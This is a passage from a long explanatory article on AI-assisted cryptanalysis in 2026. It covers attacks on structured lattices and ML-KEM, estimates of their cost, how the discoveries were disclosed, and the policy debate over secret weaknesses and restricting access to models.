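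The refutation still matters for theory because researchers had used the hypothesis to derive limits on how fast anyone could solve many other problems. Those limits have now lost their support, though the problems may still be hard. The refutation also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, because a subexponential running time can grow faster than any polynomial.

### Lattice attacks built on the refutation

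A search for a secret key can be written as a SAT problem, but a faster SAT algorithm does not necessarily threaten a cipher, because the formula also needs variables for all the cipher's intermediate steps. If a formula for AES-128 has 10,000 variables, the new algorithm's running time depends on all 10,000, while trying every key takes 2^128 attempts. The algorithm therefore helps an attacker only when the key search can be written as a very compact formula.

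*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes such an attack on Ring-LWE, a form of learning with errors in which the secret is a single list of *n* numbers. The document lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from the cryptographer Nigel Smart.

In the simplest case, every secret number is 0 or 1, every error has one of four known values, and the modulus is a power of two, such as 4,096. The attacker first replaces every number in the equations with its remainder after division by 16. The equations remain valid because 16 divides 4,096, and only four bits of each number are left. A wrong secret fits any one equation with probability 4/16, so it fits all *n* equations with probability 4^−*n*. There are 2^*n* possible secrets, so the chance that any wrong one fits them all is at most 2^−*n*.

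Next, the attacker writes the equations as a network of small tables connected by shared bits. Smart's network has two stages whatever the size of *n*, so it needs only about 4*n* connections. The usual fast way to multiply two lists of *n* numbers has about log *n* stages. A network built that way would be too large, because the extra stages would cancel the saving from the theorem behind the refutation, which is only a factor of about √(log *n*) in the exponent.

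The theorem then gives a running time of 2 to the power of 4*n*/√(log 4*n*), again with an unknown constant in the exponent. If the constant is 1 and *n* = 256, the exponent is 1,024/√10, or about 324, which is worse than trying all 2^256 secrets. The attack would be faster than trying every secret only when *n* passed 16,384. Even that is far too optimistic, because the underlying algorithm needs astronomically large inputs before it saves anything, so Smart gives no size at which the attack would overtake ordinary lattice attacks.

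This version of the attack doesn't apply to ML-KEM, whose modulus is the prime 3,329. Smart extends it to other moduli and other kinds of secret, but under further assumptions.

### The equations behind ML-KEM

ML-KEM, the US standard for post-quantum key exchange, already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages in Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, published by the security company Trail of Bits).

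The small learning-with-errors example from the beginning, which uses remainders after division by 17, can also show how ML-KEM hides a bit. The receiver's secret is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and the public key is the pair of slightly wrong equations 4*x* + 7*y* = 14 and 2*x* + 9*y* = 16.

The sender adds the two equations to get 6*x* + 16*y* = 30, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. To send a 0, the sender transmits the coefficients 6 and 16 with the result 13. To send a 1, the sender adds 8, about half of 17, and transmits 4 instead of 13. The receiver knows *x* and *y*, calculates that the result should be 13, and checks whether the transmitted result is close to 13 or about half of 17 away. In the real scheme, the sender also multiplies the equations by small random numbers and adds fresh errors, so that an eavesdropper can't tell how the equations were combined.

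ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, also has two equations in two unknowns, but each unknown, coefficient and result is a list of 256 numbers. The length of the lists is the ring degree, *n*, and the number of unknown lists is the rank, *k*. Lists multiply as they do in HAWK, so multiplying by ζ turns (1, 2, 0, 3) into (−3, 1, 2, 0).

The two equations have four lists of coefficients, 1,024 numbers in total. Plain learning with errors would need 262,144 coefficients for 512 equations in 512 unknowns.

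The larger versions, ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024, keep *n* at 256 and raise *k* to 3 and 4. This lets every version use the same fast routine for multiplying lists. It also gives finer control over security, because *n* has to be a power of two, and a scheme with one secret list would jump from 512 secret numbers to 1,024. ML-DSA, the matching signature standard, hides its secret key in similar equations, also with lists of 256.

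### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Anthropic released four papers on lattices on 30 November 2026. The most important one presents a quantum algorithm that unreleased Claude models found for structured lattices, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The algorithm solves certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of learning with errors.

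The new algorithm works on lattices made from lists whose length is a power of two and which multiply in the way just described. Because of this structure, multiplying a short vector in the lattice by ζ gives another vector of the same length, so anyone who finds one short vector immediately has *n* of them, not counting their negatives. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignore this structure. The new algorithm uses it, and its advantage grows with the length of the lists.

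Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, had received the results two weeks before the release. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as

*n*^(poly(*k*) log *n*),

where poly(*k*) is some polynomial in the rank. If *k* stays fixed, this is a quasi-polynomial time. It grows faster than any polynomial in *n* but far more slowly than an exponential.

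The expression *n*^(log *n*) equals 2^((log *n*)²). Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises log *n* from 8 to 9, so the exponent rises from 64 to 81. For the best earlier attacks, doubling the size of the lists roughly doubles the exponent.

Daniel Simon's failed algorithm in August addressed the dihedral coset problem. Cryptographers already had a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a related problem, but it needed a quasi-polynomial number of samples. The known way of converting standard learning with errors into that related problem supplies only a polynomial number, so the earlier algorithm didn't threaten lattice schemes.

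For comparison, *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that solves some forms of plain learning with errors in subexponential time. The table shows how much these improvements differ. Its numbers are exponents of two, so 64 means 2^64 steps, with every unknown constant and poly(*k*) set to 1.

| Running time | Exponent at *n* = 256 | Exponent at *n* = 2^20 |
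|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, 2^*n* | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 3-SAT, bound proved in Lean | 815 | 4.4 million |
| 3-SAT, bound in OpenAI's paper | 272 | 1.01 million |
| Plain learning with errors (Hu) | 149 | 399,000 |
| 2^√*n* | 16 | 1,024 |
| Structured lattices, *n*^(log *n*) | 64 | 400 |
| A polynomial, *n*³ | 24 | 60 |

The table uses *n* for the number of variables in 3-SAT, the number of secret values for Hu, and the ring degree for Anthropic, so it compares rates of growth, not attacks on the same scheme. All the rows between the first and the last are subexponential, but at *n* = 2^20, Hu's algorithm and the 3-SAT algorithm are still much closer to exhaustive search than to *n*^(log *n*). Anthropic's result is therefore a far larger theoretical advance on its problem than Smart's attack is, even though CIRG describes both kinds of attack as asymptotic improvements on structured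 lattices.

### From 2^64 to more than 2^1000

The entry of 64 for *n* = 256 looks alarming because ML-KEM uses that ring degree. Quantum operations would be much slower and more expensive than ordinary ones, but an attack needing only 2^64 of them would be a serious long-term threat to ML-KEM.

CIRG estimated how many quantum operations the attack would actually need against the smallest versions of both standards, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, with help from AI models that also tried to optimize the attack. It found that even under assumptions that favour the attacker, 2^1000 operations would be far too few. By comparison, NIST intended ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES-128, for which exhaustive search takes 2^128 operations.

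The gap comes from a polynomial in the rank *k* that *n*^(log *n*) leaves out. This polynomial multiplies the exponent, not the running time. CIRG doesn't specify the polynomial, but if it were *k*⁴, a rank of 2 would multiply the exponent of 64 by 16, giving 2^1024. The relevant rank may also be higher than 2. The lattice that attackers usually build for ML-KEM-512 contains the errors as well as the secret, so its rank is 4 or 5. At a rank of 4, even *k*² would give 2^1024.

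Constants can have the same effect. In asymptotic notation, *n*^(log *n*) and *n*^(16 log *n*) both count as *n*^(O(log *n*)), but for *n* = 256 the first is 2^64 and the second is 2^1024. CIRG's formula also ignores polynomial factors, and an extra factor of *n*^10 would add 80 to the exponent of 2 at this size.

A simple model shows where such an attack might become useful. Suppose the older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) operations, which is 2^128 for *n* = 256, and the new one takes 2^(16(log *n*)²). The number 16 is the smallest whole number that puts the new attack above 2^1000 at *n* = 256, so the model probably underestimates how many operations the new attack needs.

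| Ring degree, *n* | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^1,600 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,704 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

In this model, the new attack overtakes the old one between 4,096 and 8,192, where neither is feasible. If every atom in the Earth were a processor that had performed 2^50 operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed only about 2^275 operations. An MIT cryptographer quoted by Inquisitr said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", which seems to be an understatement.

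The table also depends on increasing *n*, which is fixed in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They become stronger by adding lists, which also makes the new attack harder. If the polynomial were *k*⁴, going from two lists to four would raise the exponent from 1,024 to 16,384, while an older attack's exponent would roughly double. The designers fixed the list length at 256 mainly for convenience, but this also keeps the standards away from the sizes at which the new algorithm does well.

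FN-DSA, the planned standard based on the signature scheme Falcon, instead keeps the rank low and moves from lists of 512 to lists of 1,024 for higher security, which raises (log *n*)² only from 81 to 100. Of the three schemes, it is the one that grows in the direction where the new attack gains most. Its lists are still far shorter than the algorithm seems to need, so this doesn't mean that FN-DSA is weak. CIRG's numerical estimate doesn't cover FN-DSA. Ryan includes it among the standards whose strength researchers should reassess, and adds that the size of the modulus and of the errors can also determine whether an attack works.

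### What the papers mean for unstructured lattices

Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattice systems, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Other findings in its papers strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography on unstructured lattices. CIRG regards these results together as meaningful evidence that unstructured systems will resist quantum computers.

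The formula for the new attack is consistent with that view. In a plain lattice, each list contains a single number, so the attack has no long lists to exploit and the rank equals the full dimension, which is several hundred in practice. The attack's running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so it offers no advantage against plain lattices.

The failed search for other attacks is weaker evidence, since its value depends on how hard the models searched. Claude Mythos Preview improved the attack on seven-round AES only after a researcher told it to keep going. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each. Without those details, it is hard to tell how reassuring Anthropic's report is.

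Hu's algorithm also suggests that asymptotic weaknesses are not limited to structured lattices. It applies to plain learning with errors, runs on ordinary computers and comes with a proof. It needs only slightly more than *n* equations, whereas many attacks assume the attacker can collect far more.

But the improvement is tiny at any realistic size. The running time is 2 to the power of a constant times *n*/ln ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For *n* = 512, ln ln *n* is about 1.8, and even for *n* = 10^100 it is only 5.4. If the modulus grows like a fixed power of *n*, the proof also requires errors that grow more slowly than any power of *n*. Hu notes that the analysis doesn't directly apply to ML-KEM, because ML-KEM's structure makes its coefficients depend on one another. So structure can hinder an attack as well as help it, although in this case it may only block the proof.

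The quantum theorist Scott Aaronson thinks the standards should have avoided structured lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) recalls asking "why dance on the ledge?" when NIST selected its schemes in 2022, and never hearing an answer that fully made sense to him. The usual answer is that structured lattices allow smaller keys. A public key for FrodoKEM-640, a scheme based on plain learning with errors, is 9,616 bytes, about 12 times as large as one for ML-KEM-512. That difference matters for a web browser opening many connections, but it is acceptable for many other uses. The new result strengthens Aaronson's argument because a specific algorithm now supports what was only a general worry about structure in 2022.

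### Whether anyone can make the attack practical

Aaronson wrote his first assessment before seeing the paper. He concluded that the structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but that large constants made the attack impractical for now. He added that constants often improve.

Aaronson qualified this in an update after Anthropic released the details. In the update, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he called the exponential dependence on rank the most important new information. He now thinks the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether researchers can reduce that dependence.

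That is harder than improving an ordinary constant factor. A program that runs a thousand times faster lowers the exponent by only 10, for example from 1,024 to 1,014. To bring the attack on ML-KEM-512 down to 2^128, researchers would have to reduce the multiplier in the exponent from more than 16 to 2. They would need a new idea, such as a different way of handling rank, and not just better engineering.

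Such ideas do turn up, as when the attack on HAWK nearly halved the dimension of the search in one step. But that attack built on the best existing one and improved on it at every size in use. Anthropic's quantum algorithm is far less effective than the best existing attack on ML-KEM and would have to match it before it could weaken ML-KEM.

CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will make the standards easier to break. A better algorithm could lower the ring degree at which the attack outperforms older methods from, say, a million to 10,000 without making ML-KEM any less secure.

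Ryan says the result does "not yet" break the standards. He expects experts to need weeks or months to work out the implications, and recommends no immediate action. CIRG likewise recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break older public-key schemes with far fewer resources.

Anthropic says it tried to turn the method into a practical threat and couldn't. It also said the algorithm had lowered its "long-term confidence" in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. These positions are compatible. Anthropic's failure is some evidence that the next step is difficult, but the algorithm had received only two weeks of outside review by the time of the release, and most specialists had not yet studied it.

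Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the work weakens the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". That wording blurs the distinction between the theoretical result and its effect on the standards' keys. The difference between exponential and quasi-polynomial time is enormous for large enough lists, but the best known attack hasn't improved at all for the lists of 256 in the standards.

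NIST had made no statement by 1 December, according to Ryan. When it does, it will have to decide how much protection it wants against attacks that don't exist yet. The 2^1000 estimate is good evidence about the present algorithm, but it doesn't rule out a successor that uses the same structure but depends less on rank.

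## Disclosing an attack and responding to it

Anthropic could publish its quantum algorithm for structured lattices in full because nobody can run it. A practical attack on a widely used algorithm would be much harder to disclose, and the usual procedure for software bugs is only a limited guide.

Someone who finds a bug in a program normally reports it privately to the program's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, users install it, and the finder publishes the details, often after about 90 days. No single maintainer can fix a flaw in an algorithm, because thousands of companies may have built the algorithm into browsers, phones, bank cards and factory equipment. A standards body can withdraw its approval, but it can't change those companies' products. Both ends of a connection must also support a replacement before anyone can switch the old algorithm off, so the change takes years.

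A replacement algorithm comes too late for some data, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and read it once an attack becomes practical. The NSA, the US code-breaking agency, warns that adversaries are already doing this, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). If a hospital sends a file in 2027 that should stay private for 20 years, adopting a new key exchange in 2030 won't protect any copy already recorded. Replacing signatures is less urgent in this respect, because a forger has to fool someone who still trusts the old algorithm.

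Announcing that a particular algorithm has a weakness could help attackers' models find it, even if the announcement reveals no mathematics. In the work on six-round Keccak, a model found an attack after a person falsely told it that someone had already solved the problem.

### The HAWK and lattice disclosures

HAWK was an easy case because its designers were easy to contact and nobody had deployed it. Anthropic told them about the attack in June 2026 and gave advance copies of its results to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers had already had four to eight weeks to study the attack, and they withdrew HAWK the next day.

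Ducas told Leiden University, in explaining the decision, that people could still use HAWK securely but that it would then be too inefficient to compete. The team had pushed for maximum efficiency, and he concedes that "we went one step too far" compared with the schemes that are now standards. He also sees an advantage in leaving the competition, since the team can now study the ideas behind HAWK without the pressure of standardization.

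Anthropic probably couldn't have kept the weakness to itself for much longer, because other researchers were already working on their own attacks.

Anthropic shared the lattice results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Researchers discussed the work that month at a closed MIT meeting hosted by the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Rumours spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it didn't concern RSA, according to Martin's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

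Stephen Weis of Anthropic then added to the speculation by sharing the website of a new group that advises on cryptographic breaks. He later explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Anthropic published the four papers on 30 November.

No attacker could have used the lattice algorithm during those two weeks, so keeping it secret did not directly protect anyone. The main benefit of the delay was that outside experts had a preliminary assessment ready on the day of publication. Anthropic released Lean proofs with the papers, but Martin reports that only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers' claims. If they missed a mismatch, a proof could be correct but prove a different theorem from the one claimed in the paper.

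### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

The group whose website Weis shared, CIRG, includes Vaikuntanathan and Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT, Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Cryptography researchers form new group*. Its members advise on how to disclose a break, inform the people it affects, and prepare for the next one. CIRG could partly make up for the lack of a single maintainer, but it depends on laboratories to show it their results.

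CIRG advises organizations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography and to choose the highest security level that each application can support. Going from the smallest version of ML-KEM to the largest increases the public key from 800 to 1,568 bytes, which most applications can probably handle.

CIRG wants NIST and other bodies to standardize more public-key schemes with different designs, even if they are less efficient. Vaikuntanathan has likewise complained that the field often preferred efficiency to cautious assumptions. HAWK supports his point, though the competition exposed the problem before anyone depended on the scheme.

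The group's request that laboratories report failed attempts may be the hardest to satisfy. A list of systems that a strong model couldn't break would help NIST choose what to standardize. But attackers would also learn from the list which systems to skip, and they might infer from what it leaves out which ones the model did break.

### Hybrids and replaceable designs

CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. In the most common example, a secure web connection, the browser and server do two key exchanges, one with ML-KEM and one with an older method, usually based on elliptic curves. They then hash the two results together to get the key that encrypts their traffic.

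In a simplified version with single digits, the older method might give both sides a 7 and ML-KEM might give them a 4. The two sides add the digits and use the last digit of the total, 1, as their key. An attacker who breaks only the older method learns the 7, but the key could still be any of the ten digits, so the attacker has to break ML-KEM as well.

About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, typically paired with an elliptic-curve scheme, according to Martin. The pairing protects users if someone finds a way to break either scheme with an ordinary computer. It gives much less protection against the attack Anthropic published, because a quantum computer large enough to run that attack would easily break the elliptic-curve scheme too. Protecting against a better quantum attack on structured lattices requires a second post-quantum scheme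 based on different mathematics, which is one reason CIRG wants more standards.

A replaceable design lets an operator change one algorithm without rebuilding the system. TLS 1.3, the current protocol for secure web connections, works this way. The browser sends a list of the key-exchange methods it supports and the server picks one, so an operator can retire a method by removing it from the server's list. If the server keeps accepting a broken method to support old customers, those customers remain exposed.

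Some devices have their signature check fixed in a chip. If that signature scheme fails, an attacker can forge software updates for these devices, and their owners have to replace the hardware.

Changing algorithms carries its own risks. On 1 December Ryan advised people who already use ML-KEM to do nothing for the moment, because a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than the new algorithm was. His advice is compatible with the government's calls for speed, which began the next day, because they mainly concern people who still depend on RSA and elliptic curves.

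### Weaknesses that remain secret

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a flaw in a system where an attack would have immediate consequences, and a version of that problem arose within months.

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) and *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026), both early coverage, linked the announcement to the lattice papers.

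Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement that corrected this impression. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

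Outsiders have had to guess what was discovered, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main clues. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

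The NSA's guidance fits Valsorda's theory fairly well. The agency tells operators to remove several methods, including some that secure websites and cryptocurrencies, but allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange if RSA had a serious new weakness at that size. But the guidance is for national security systems, where the methods on the removal list were already unapproved, so the NSA might have listed them even if nobody had found a new weakness.

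"Broken" could also describe attacks of very different speeds. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 operations. An attack that took 2^110 would be a major result, but it would still take more than 30,000 years at the Bitcoin network's rate. An attack that took 2^70 would be an emergency. The government's claim that there is no immediate threat suggests that the attack takes far more than 2^70 operations or has some other limitation, but outsiders cannot check.

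This vagueness caused problems. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and its price fell sharply after the announcement. Soghoian worries that organizations will now rush an upgrade as large as the Y2K repairs, without the years of planning and testing that preceded those repairs.

### Responses in December

NIST has been less forthcoming than the NSA. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up their transition, starting with critical systems. Soghoian points out that NIST named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private disclosures.

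NIST also promised a more aggressive timetable for retiring older algorithms, only six weeks after it had approved its report *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026).

In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called for faster migration for critical systems and sensitive data, but recommended a measured approach for most users.

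The deadlines reported by Otto, by Matishak and Martin, and in the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI show how long the change will take.

| Systems | Deadline for post-quantum cryptography |
|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Most important US government systems, key exchange | 2030 |
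| Most important US government systems, signatures | 2031 |
| All other US government systems | 2035 |

Google set its target before the December announcements and has since said it will move faster. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years but decided to finish by mid-2027. Both companies know what the weaknesses are, so their decision is probably the best public evidence that the weaknesses are serious.

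### Whether the timing favours defenders

Green argues that public-key schemes are more exposed to AI than symmetric ciphers, and that the timing favours defenders. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, also considers the mathematical assumptions behind public-key encryption weak enough for AI to break.

The results of 2026 support the claim about public-key schemes. A public key has to determine the secret key while hiding it, which requires a problem with a lot of mathematical structure, and a model can search that structure for a shortcut. HAWK lost much of its security at every key size this way. Designers of symmetric ciphers have more freedom to avoid such structure and can add rounds as a safety margin. The best attack on AES-128 still reaches only seven of its ten rounds. The secret weaknesses are probably in public-key schemes too, since the recommended remedy,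 post-quantum cryptography, replaces only those schemes.

AI-driven cryptanalysis comes at a favourable time because organizations had already had to start replacing their public-key cryptography to protect against quantum computers. If a model had found a serious weakness in elliptic curves ten years ago, there would have been no post-quantum standard to move to. Many browsers now use one such standard, ML-KEM.

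Ryan notes that protocols use the new signature schemes much less often than ML-KEM, because designers prioritized protecting traffic that eavesdroppers might store. That was sensible when the main danger was a future quantum computer. But if an ordinary computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures, an attacker could impersonate websites even when the connection used a hybrid key exchange.

### Who should have access to the models

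Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and added safeguards against developing attacks on widely used cryptography. Similar safeguards had already kept two models out of CryptanalysisBench.

The NSA is considering going much further, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two unnamed sources said its proposals included security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users could do. They also said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. Reuters couldn't establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett,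 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The case for restrictions is strongest when an attack affects a deployed system. If replacing an algorithm takes five years and a model can find an attack on it in a week, anyone with access to the model could exploit the attack for years. Advance briefings let governments protect their most sensitive systems first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

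But the NSA also breaks codes, and seeing new attacks first would let it use them before anyone repaired the flaw. Soghoian thinks the government's process for weighing secrecy against public safety already favours secrecy. He wants independent cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them, and he wants NIST to speak for the government.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, draws a useful distinction. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research that produces them, because a few laboratories or one country can't contain mathematics. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

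Liu and colleagues go further and want the tools themselves to be public. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, that a cipher should remain secure even if everyone knows how it works. They think designers can't apply that principle properly if only a few companies own the best tools for testing ciphers. Their team is based mainly in China and used several open-weight models, so their results also suggest that restrictions on American companies would leave many capable attackers elsewhere.

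The principle leaves open whether to publish a working attack on P-256 next week. Withholding the method for a limited time is easy to defend if organizations use that time to replace the algorithm. A pause in research is much harder to defend, because governments and companies are urging everyone to adopt ML-KEM and ML-DSA quickly and, if the reports of a pause are accurate, some of the strongest models have stopped looking for flaws in them.
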